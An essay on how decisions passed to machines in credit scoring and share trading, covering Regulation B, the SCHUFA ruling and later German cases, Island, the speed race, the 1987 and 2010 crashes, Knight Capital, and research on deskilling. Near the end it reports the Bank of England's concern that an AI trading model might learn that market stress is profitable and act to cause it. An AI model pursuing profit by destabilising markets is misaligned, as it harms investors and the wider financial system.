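American regulators examined credit scoring within two decades of the first scorecards, but they were looking for discrimination. In the early 1970s lenders commonly discounted a wife's earnings or asked for her husband's signature. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited discrimination by sex and marital status, and two years later Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds. Many people saw scoring as a remedy for discrimination because a scorecard could leave out the applicant's sex.

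Age was more difficult, because it helps to predict repayment. The Federal Reserve dealt with the problem in Regulation B, which implements the Act. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.2 Definitions* (2022), a scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" if it meets four conditions:

- its data come from a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period;
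- its purpose is to judge creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests;
- its developers used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it;
- the lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

A system that meets these conditions may consider age, provided that it doesn't count old age against anyone. This was a serious technical review for its time. The fourth condition dealt with gradual change, but only in how well the score predicts.

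BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* explains that a system that ignores age does not have to meet the standard. According to BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores*, scores from credit bureaus, the agencies that collect people's borrowing records, leave age out and so fall outside the definition. Regulation B classifies every system that does not meet the standard as "judgmental", the same category as a loan officer's opinion. A bank could let a program decide every application without human involvement, and the law might still classify its method as judgmental. The category makes sense for a rule about age, but it does not distinguish decisions made by people from those made by programs.

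The official commentary also favours scoring systems. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.2*, these systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid unequal treatment, which could "conceivably occur" when a lender combines a score with individual discretion. A lender worried about a discrimination claim therefore has a reason to restrict officers' freedom to override the score, even though someone concerned about delegation might see that freedom as a safeguard.

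Noel Capon, a marketing scholar, came closer to objecting to delegation. In *Credit Scoring Systems: A Critical Analysis* (1982), he complained that lenders would use any characteristic that correlated with repayment, whether or not anyone could explain the connection. His examples included the first letter of an applicant's surname. He thought lenders should judge people on matters related to repayment, above all their own payment history.

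Part of Capon's objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate score, since a person might still resent losing a loan because of her surname. But he objected more to the grounds for the decision than to a machine making it. Credit bureau scores later met much of his demand by relying on people's borrowing records, and lenders could accept his criticism without returning any decisions to loan officers.

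### A number that moves to new uses

Fair, Isaac's first scorecards worked only for the lender whose records they were built from, and an applicant's score disappeared once the lender had made its decision. Around 1980 the company began building scorecards from bureau records alone. A bank could now score people who had not applied and send credit card offers to those above its cut-off. Poon points out that this reversed the order of events, because the lender assessed customers before they had asked for anything. By the early 1990s all three large American bureaus were selling FICO scores, named after Fair, Isaac, to any lender that wanted them.

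Mortgages came next. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support home lending, buy loans from mortgage lenders, so lenders generally follow their standards. Those standards had been thick rulebooks, which brokers had learned to get round by tidying up the credit reports they compiled. Freddie Mac wanted information that brokers could not alter. In a letter dated 11 July 1995, it endorsed bureau scores, with a FICO score of 660 as its threshold for prime loans, and Fannie Mae had adopted the same convention by October. According to Poon's *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (2009), Fair, Isaac had hoped to design a special score for mortgages. Freddie Mac instead chose the general score that Fair, Isaac had developed for credit cards and small loans.

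Freddie Mac had evidence for its threshold, since borrowers with scores under 620 were 18 times more likely to face foreclosure than those above 660. It intended 660 as a soft minimum, because its software also considered the property, the borrower's income and the terms of the loan. But underwriters, investors and regulators soon treated 660 as the boundary between prime and subprime lending. The threshold became firmer because so many people relied on it, much as passive supervision became the norm in air defence.

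In 1996 Senator Carol Moseley-Braun commissioned a report from Freddie Mac on how automated underwriting and credit scoring affected the range of families who borrow to buy homes, which was a good question about fairness and access. The report used FICO scores as a proxy for "creditworthiness", a familiar word that lawmakers had long associated with a person's character.

In the 1990s American insurers also began to use credit records to set car and home insurance premiums. This caused more argument than most earlier steps, perhaps because few drivers could see what an unpaid bill had to do with their driving. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2007 that such scores predicted car insurance claims, but California, Massachusetts and Hawaii do not let car insurers use them. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) lists renting and employment as further uses, although American employers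 generally receive a credit report without the score. Each user of the score bought a number that already existed and decided how much weight to give it, so none had to propose a general system for rating people.

### The SCHUFA ruling

European law limits the delegation of decisions to machines. France adopted such a rule in 1978, and the EU followed in 1995. The current version, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies even if the decision is accurate, so legislators had clearly argued about whether machines should make such decisions. But the word "solely" seemed to exempt any decision that a person signed, and the EU's Court of Justice did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023.

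The case began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its methods, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions about contracts. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. The woman then went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

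In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision under Article 22 by producing a score, where that score plays a determining role in whether the applicant gets a loan. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA calculated it automatically, which met the condition about automated processing. For the third condition, a significant effect on the applicant, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that the lender "draws strongly" on the score, and that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

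The ruling thus treated the calculation of the score as the decision, rather than the signature. A bank employee might read the file and sign the letter, but that would not change how SCHUFA had produced the score.

The judges gave a practical reason for this reading. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic, but applicants would be unable to obtain it if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculates scores. Under the ruling, an agency may produce a decisive score only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

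In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing question the premise that the score decides. In their experience, agencies' contracts typically tell lenders to consider other factors as well. But a contract clause is weak evidence of what lenders do, just as Tesla's instruction to watch the road is weak evidence that drivers watch it. Their warning that the test will be hard to apply is more convincing, because the Court of Justice took its finding about how banks behave from the court in Wiesbaden, and another court might find something different.

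The test also makes a score's status depend on how the buyer uses it. As Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could be a decision if one bank treats it as final, but only information if another weighs it with other factors. The agency has to know which it is before it processes the data, but it may not know how its customers will use the score. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act avoids this problem by requiring agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are used.

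In February 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a woman was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mobile phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. On the invented scorecard above, the bank could tell the applicant that she would have scored 85 if she had never paid late. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court applied this ruling to SCHUFA and rejected the Hessian commissioner's view that the agency had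 disclosed enough.

### Who has to prove it

German courts have since disagreed about how an applicant can show that a score was decisive. The regional court LG Bayreuth held in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that if a company pays for a score, the score may be presumed to have strongly influenced its decision unless proven otherwise. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes similar rulings in Bamberg and Leipzig. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich instead demanded specific proof about the individual case, and the claimants lost. Those courts pointed out that lending rules require banks to consider income and assets too, but the rules don't show whether a bank actually did so. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2026), also required findings about an actual automated decision and its effects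 before anyone could claim an explanation.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back to Dresden (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the crucial question is whether a company relied decisively on the score when deciding about the contract. SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now, but Hesse (2026) writes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that the judges made it easier for consumers to prove their case. In her commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) complains that the rulings received hardly any attention because SCHUFA is already replacing its old scoring model, but she still regards them as a dangerous precedent.

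SCHUFA had reasons besides the European ruling to change its scoring model. According to Blasek (2025), the old model used more than 250 criteria for six industry scores, and over 100 of them were partly hard to explain. The company says it began working on transparency in 2022, before the ruling.

German legislators also tried to give scoring a firmer legal basis. The Bundestag first debated a clause on credit scores, section 37a of the federal data protection law, in May 2024, but the bill stalled when the governing coalition broke up, according to the consumer federation vzbv. Lawmakers later returned to the idea. New consumer credit rules took effect in Germany on 20 November 2026. The EU directive behind them gives people a right to human intervention when a lender's assessment *involves* automated processing of their data. That condition is much easier to meet than "solely", and the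 applicant does not have to prove that the score was decisive. But the human intervention might only be a second employee following the same score.

### American rules in 2026

In the United States, Regulation B used to recognise *disparate-impact liability*, under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate if its policy disadvantaged a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that the bureau removed this test on 22 April 2026 and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such liability. Its reason was that the regulation should match the statute.

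The change could matter a great deal for scoring, because software has no intentions. A claimant who sues under the Act will now have to look for intent in the people who chose the software or its data. She may still be able to challenge discriminatory effects under other laws, since Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

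The change drew about 64,500 comments, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), and the bureau acknowledged that most commenters opposed it. The rule took effect on 21 July. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group sued, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second suit against the rule. The dispute concerns disparate impact, special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and statements that discourage applicants. None of these issues is about whether a computer program should decide who gets a loan. The public argues plenty about credit, so a lack of interest in lending can't explain the lack of debate about delegation.

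Scores used for mortgages also go through a technical review. Under the rules in the eCFR, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must validate and approve any credit score model they require, which includes assessing the score itself and its effect on their business. The rules describe a credit score as a product of a statistical tool "used by a person who makes or arranges a loan". That description is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a lender who consults a score from one who always follows it.

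### Applying the test to other decisions

The idea that a score can itself be a decision could apply well beyond credit. An employer might use software to rank job applicants, or a welfare office might use it to pick out claims for fraud investigation. Either could say that the software only advises, and a court would need evidence about what happens to people after they receive a bad result.

The SCHUFA test requires separate figures for good and bad results, especially the share of people with a bad result whom the official turns down. An overall override rate doesn't show how often a low score leads to a refusal. In the example of 1,000 loan applications, the officer overrode the card 3% of the time and refused 280 (93%) of the 300 people below the cut-off. If only 30 people had fallen below the cut-off and she had approved them all, her override rate would still have been 3%, but nobody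 would have lost a loan because of a low score.

Even a refusal rate of 93% might be a coincidence, because people with low scores often have low incomes, and an officer who never looked at the score might refuse most of them anyway. A better test is to compare applicants just below the cut-off with those just above it. Someone with 69 points differs very little from someone with 70, so if the bank approves 15% of the first group and 95% of the second, the cut-off is almost certainly the reason. Where software ranks people without a cut-off, it would be more useful to compare decisions made with the ranking to decisions made without it.

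A rejected applicant cannot produce any of this evidence. The lender or employer has the records, if anyone kept them, and the company that made the software may know only what result it sent. The German dispute over the burden of proof therefore matters. If the applicant must prove that a score was decisive, organisations are safer the fewer records they keep. A presumption like the one in Bayreuth gives them a reason to collect the figures they will need to rebut the claim.

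Organisations could also respond by adding paperwork. PayTechLaw advises lenders who don't want the score to play the determining role to show that it only supports an overall assessment, and suggests that documenting human involvement may help. This is sound legal advice, and it could lead some banks to give their officers real discretion. But an officer could also write a careful paragraph about every applicant and still follow the score, in which case the bank would make the same 280 refusals.

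## Algorithmic trading: many private steps that no one decided on as a whole

The EU's Court of Justice could treat a SCHUFA score as a decision because one company calculated it and banks followed it. The automation of share trading has no comparable single decision, because exchanges, brokers, trading firms and regulators each automated part of the work over about four decades. The sociologist Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra spent years looking for a common political project behind these changes. In *Markets in Milliseconds*, the opening chapter of *Automating Finance* (2019), he reports finding many scattered projects instead, some far from the exchanges' leadership, and concludes that financial automation "just sort of happened".

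One institution, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did have a general aim. It regulates American stock markets and had favoured automation since 1963. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra (2014) explain in *Insurgent capitalism* that the SEC could hardly oversee dealers who traded by telephone, and hoped a central computer would make their prices visible. Later it also wanted trading venues to compete. It could pursue both aims without considering whether programs should choose what to buy and sell.

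### From the trading floor to the matching engine

On the New York Stock Exchange, a member called a *specialist* ran the auction in each stock. After paperwork overwhelmed Wall Street in the late 1960s, the exchange began sending small orders to the floor electronically in 1976. Its members owned it, and according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*, they welcomed technology that didn't affect their own position. In 1980 the exchange's chairman said that its systems respected "the crucial importance of human judgment in making execution decisions". At that point the computer only delivered the order. By the early 1990s it did much of the processing too, but specialists "still had to basically press the button", as the economist Larry Harris put it. This is close to level 5 at the loan desk.

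Electronic routing also let a firm send orders for hundreds of different shares at once, which was called program trading. One use was index arbitrage, buying shares and selling futures on the same index, or the reverse, when their prices drift apart. Some firms combined program trading with portfolio insurance, a strategy for protecting pension funds from a falling market. As prices dropped, a formula set how many shares or futures the fund should sell. The fund had delegated the choice of when and how much to sell to the formula, even if a broker in a Chicago trading pit still shouted out the order.

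The next step came from a dispute on NASDAQ, where customers had to trade through dealers. In 1984 NASDAQ introduced a system for small electronic orders to reduce the dealers' labour costs. Some dealers stopped processing these orders during the crash of 1987, so the SEC pushed NASDAQ to make the dealers' quoted prices binding. Traders in lower Manhattan then learned to profit from dealers who were slow to update their quotes. Josh Levine, who wrote software for these traders, co-founded Island, which opened in 1996 and let customers trade with one another without a dealer.

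Island's *matching engine*, the program that paired buy orders with sell orders, responded in about two milliseconds, while an older electronic venue could take two seconds. Levine published the instructions for connecting other programs to it. NASDAQ had originally banned connecting programs to its own terminals because it had designed them for people at keyboards. One trading firm found that the ten-millisecond delay from Kansas City put it at a disadvantage, so it paid to move its computers into Island's building, an arrangement now called co-location. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra write that by about 2008, a share-trading venue in North America, Western Europe or East Asia could hardly operate without Island's main features.

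Levine succeeded in opening up a market that had favoured insiders. A program took over the dealers' job of standing between buyers and sellers, and Island's speed made it practical for other programs to set prices. The economist Lawrence Glosten had argued in 1994 that markets would tend towards this design anyway. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra doubt it, pointing out that in 2014 dealers still handled most trading in US government bonds, which were very well suited to an electronic market.

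In 2000 the SEC ordered exchanges to quote prices in cents instead of eighths and sixteenths of a dollar (Pastina and Labovitz 2017, *The Hybrid Market*). The larger increments had kept trading expensive, but the smaller ones spread the available shares over more prices, so a large order was harder to fill at any one price. Markets Media's *Market Structure Changes Assessed* traces the growth of algorithmic trading to this change, which led brokers to use programs to cut large orders into small pieces. The investor still decided what to buy, and the program chose the timing and size of each piece.

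With so many venues, a customer could get a worse price on one than another was offering. To address this, the SEC adopted Regulation NMS by three votes to two on 6 April 2005, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How to Reform Equity*. The regulation generally bars a venue from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but it protects only prices that a computer can trade against immediately. If a specialist wanted several seconds to consider an order, other venues could ignore his price.

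This was the closest American regulators came to choosing machines over people, and the vote was close. But the two commissioners who opposed the rule objected mainly that it interfered with competition between markets. Traflet and Gruver (2015) argue that high-frequency trading, in which programs make tiny profits on huge numbers of trades, could not exist on its present scale without decimal prices, Regulation NMS and several other changes, including the decline of the specialists and the conversion of exchanges into companies. People had debated each change separately.

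### The speed race as a game

Suppose the price of a share-index future rises in Chicago. For a few milliseconds, sellers in New Jersey still offer the matching shares at the old price, and the firm whose order arrives first can buy them cheaply. Suppose two firms now split $10 million a year from such opportunities, and each could buy a faster connection for $3 million a year. If only one buys it, that firm's orders always arrive first. The table shows each firm's annual profit in millions of dollars.

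| | Firm B keeps its old connection | Firm B buys the faster one |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its old connection** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 7 |
| **Firm A buys the faster one** | A 7, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B keeps its old connection, A earns 7 by upgrading and 5 by waiting. If B upgrades, A earns 2 by upgrading and nothing by waiting. A therefore upgrades whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both earn 2 when they could have earned 5. In general, with a prize *V* and a cost *c*, a firm earns *V*/2 − *c* more by upgrading than by waiting, whatever its rival does. Both firms upgrade whenever *c* is less than half of *V*, and each ends up poorer by *c* than if neither had upgraded. Neither is faster than the other afterwards, so they face the same choice at the next improvement.

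A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so a connection that saves milliseconds is useless to a firm whose traders approve each order. To compete on speed, the firm has to take people out of individual trades, although it may see the connection as just an investment in equipment.

The firms could agree to hold back, but their customers might suffer. In the early 1990s, NASDAQ's dealers practised a kind of restraint by avoiding quotes in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more for many shares, and the dealers later paid a reported $910 million to settle claims against them.

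Budish, Cramton and Shim's *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) documented the race by using exchange data to compare the prices of the leading S&P 500 future and a fund that tracks the same index. In 2005 a profitable gap between the two prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds, and by 2011 it lasted seven. Traders seized these opportunities much faster but did not compete them away. The typical profit per trade barely changed, and this pair of prices alone offered about $75 million a year. One company had spent some $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13.

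Investors pay part of the cost of trading firms' competition on speed. A firm that offers to buy and sell shares must cancel its old prices when news arrives, before faster rivals can trade at them. It will sometimes be too slow, so it protects itself by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone.

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price. A trader one millisecond faster than a rival would benefit only from news that broke in the last millisecond, which is 1% of the interval. If news broke earlier, both could respond before the auction, and the better price would win.

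The proposal has drawbacks, since traders in a hurry would have to wait and could not be sure of a trade, according to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026). Major exchanges had not adopted it when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) was written. Several European venues run batch auctions alongside continuous trading, and their business grew after the EU capped trading in venues that hide their orders, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). The American exchange IEX instead delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. Batch auctions could save a lot of money, but they would do little to return decisions to people, because nobody can weigh up a trade in a tenth of a second.

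### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. A member of the official inquiry recalls in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that funds were using portfolio insurance, a formula for selling shares as prices fell, on $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The formula could work for one fund if others were willing to buy. But so many funds followed it that their selling pushed prices down, which triggered more selling. According to *10 Years After*, other traders expected this and sold first, hoping to buy the shares back more cheaply.

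The inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), is usually known by the name of its chairman, Nicholas Brady. It concluded that shares, futures and options had become one market, regulated in pieces by separate agencies. It recommended that a single agency coordinate the most important rules and that exchanges adopt *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a large fall. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates American futures, doubted that program trading had caused a downward spiral and thought prices had fallen because investors had changed their view of what shares were worth. The two sides were arguing about stability, and they could have had the same argument about human sellers following the same formula.

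The New York Stock Exchange briefly went further than either. Within days of the crash, it asked member firms to stop using its electronic routing system for index arbitrage, as WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads* reported at the time. Firms could still carry such orders to the floor by hand. The exchange later adopted narrower curbs that applied only after large price movements, and it abolished them in 2007.

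### The flash crash of 2010

In early 2010 the SEC invited comments on high-frequency trading and market structure. The response was much smaller than officials had hoped, according to the SEC Historical Society. The finance scholar James Angel later told senators that he had warned the SEC in writing five times that the market was vulnerable.

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, with prices already unsettled, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it owned. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a person had decided to sell but left the pace to a program. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

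Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Suppose investors want 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program, which sells 9% of volume, sells 900. If fast traders pass the same contracts around among themselves until volume reaches 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although investors want no more than before. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds that afternoon while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy the futures had fallen from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

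At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price had fallen by 5.1% in 13 minutes. It steadied when trading resumed, then rose by 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Individual shares kept falling for longer. As MacKenzie (2015) explains in *Mechanizing the Merc*, some trading programs cancelled their orders and withdrew when they reached their built-in risk limits, and others did so when staff switched them off. For some shares, the only orders left were placeholders at absurd prices, so Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99. Over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% different from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08.

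The staff who switched off their programs were doing what a person on the loop is supposed to do. Switching off was prudent for each firm, but many firms did it together and removed the remaining buyers, so human supervision of each program did not provide supervision of the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse. The official account drew partly on their early results, so their paper does not independently confirm it. The mutual fund's order may not fully explain the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists disagree about how much he contributed. Other academics would have found that hard to check, because the CFTC closed its trading data to them after Kirilenko's early results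 appeared.

The flash crash made people question automation itself, which most of the earlier steps had not. In a survey that June, more than 80% of financial advisers blamed too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading, and some critics wanted to ban such trading. The official report made no specific recommendations for preventing another crash and left those to an advisory committee (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010).

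### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost over $460 million in 2012 because of a program it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a series of small changes, each fairly harmless at the time. The old program split customers' orders into pieces and counted the shares until it had filled each order. In 2005 engineers moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the program. In July 2012 they installed new software that reused the signal that had once switched on the old program. A technician failed to install the new software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

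On 1 August that server received 212 customer orders and activated the old program, which could no longer tell when an order was complete. In 45 minutes Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks. It accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others.

Knight's staff were supposed to be watching for problems. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent them 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages. Senior employees saw a large position building up on a screen that showed neither the firm's limits nor a warning that Knight had exceeded them. While trying to fix the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the problem to those servers.

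Knight merged with another trading firm in July 2013 and paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC faulted Knight for inadequate controls, testing and supervision, but did not object to a program sending orders without anyone approving them. Brokers ordinarily traded that way by then.

### What regulators required

The table lists the main rules that followed these shocks.

| Measure | What it requires | Main concern |
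|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breakers, US, from 1988 | Share trading pauses if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% in a day, and stops for the day at 20% (the present thresholds) | Stability |
| Market access rule, US, 2010 | Brokers must block erroneous orders, and orders above preset limits, before they reach an exchange | Stability |
| Price bands for single shares, US, from 2013 | Nobody may trade a share too far from its recent average price | Stability |
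| Regulation SCI, US, 2014 | Exchanges and other central systems must test their technology and report serious failures | Stability |
| MiFID II, EU, from 2018 | Firms must test trading algorithms, tell regulators they use them and be able to cancel all orders at once; exchanges must offer co-location on fair terms | Stability and fairness |
| Regulation AT, US, proposed in 2015 | Certain automated traders would have had to register, test their programs and keep the source code available to officials | Stability |

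A circuit breaker gives people time to think, but a computer usually applies it. The market access rule also depends on software, because no employee could inspect millions of orders one by one. Regulators were right to want these checks, and Knight would have lost far less with an automatic limit on its total position. But through these checks, machines took over much of the work of restraining other machines. Automatic pauses can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, the price bands halted trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to value funds that held the halted shares.

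Regulation SCI did not apply to ordinary brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest of them, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

MiFID II comes closer to addressing delegation because it defines algorithmic trading by what the computer decides, such as whether to place an order, when, and at what price, "with limited or no human intervention". A companion regulation also requires firms to report the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. European officials use these reports mainly to detect market abuse, but they could also use them to measure how many decisions people still make. In 2012 the European Parliament voted for a more drastic rule that would have required every order to stay open for at least half a second, but legislators left it out of the final law.

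The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT caused a fierce argument, mostly about the secrecy of trading firms' source code. The first version would have let officials inspect the code without a subpoena. Firms replied that the code was their most valuable property and that it might leak from a government computer. A revised version in 2016 would have required the commissioners to approve an inspection first, but the firms still objected. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three general principles instead, which require exchanges to try to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.

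Responsibility also remains divided. The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* noted that no single regulator could see trading in both US government bonds and the futures based on them. The Brady report had criticized much the same problem more than thirty years earlier.

### Cheaper trading

Automation has made trading cheaper for most investors. When NASDAQ dealers kept a 25-cent gap between their buying and selling prices, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. With a one-cent gap, she would lose $10. Much of that saving came from competition and decimal prices, so automation accounts for only part of it.

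Better evidence comes from a change on the New York Stock Exchange in 2003, when software began updating published prices that clerks had entered by hand. The exchange introduced the software for different shares at different times, so the economists Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld could compare shares that had it with shares that did not yet. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, mainly for large companies.

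*Equity Trading in the 21st Century* (2010), by Angel, Harris and Chester Spatt, also found that the market had improved on most measures, but warned that some brokers gave electronic traders access to the market without adequate risk controls. Knight Capital commissioned the paper, though the three economists kept editorial control. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) similarly found that algorithms had generally improved trading in normal conditions, but that some kinds could make periods of stress worse.

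These savings may explain the lack of debate over delegating trading to algorithms just as well as the small steps do. Investors gained a little on every trade, while the harm was concentrated in a few alarming days, when regulators could propose a fix.

Recent official assessments of AI in trading still focus on stability. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, as the portfolio insurers had done. It also raised the newer possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring AI use and lacked comparable data.

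## How each step weakens the ability to question the next

After the crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange could ask firms to carry some orders to the floor by hand because brokers and clerks there still knew how to handle them. An exchange that had lost those people could not have done so. Automation can affect later decisions by changing whether people can judge a machine or manage without it. This may happen partly because people lose skills they no longer use, defer to a machine that is usually right, grow confident because nothing has gone wrong, and are blamed when something does go wrong.

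### Skills that fade without use

Engineers usually automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Bainbridge (*Ironies of Automation*, 1983) pointed out that both jobs require knowledge people keep only by using it. The machine is also likely to fail in unusual conditions, so the operator needs above-average skill despite having had little recent practice. The first supervisors of an automated plant had often run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. Automation may therefore look safe for the years before those first supervisors retire.

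Some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots controlled the aircraft by hand fairly well, although most of them rarely practised without any automatic guidance. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, however, only one avoided making a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must climb away.

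Casner and colleagues also switched off the warnings that identify faulty instruments. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong when the altimeter lagged, but 12 followed it anyway until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of them flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill had been lost. But the pattern matches research from 1971, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their physical control and lost much of their ability to follow procedures and picture the aircraft's position. Pilots need those same mental skills to notice that a computer is wrong.

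The evidence about doctors is weaker. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen but used it only on some days. In the three months before the software arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software.

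Deskilling is only one possible explanation for the decline. The clinics' total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload might have caused the decline. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. This is consistent with some other change that affected examinations both with and without the software.

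A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors also did no worse afterwards, though three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less attentive without losing their underlying skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on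 AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### Skills that people never acquire

Beginners may not learn a skill if a machine does the work from the start. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The assisted group scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill that anyone supervising AI-written code needs. Four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and their members chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is only suggestive.

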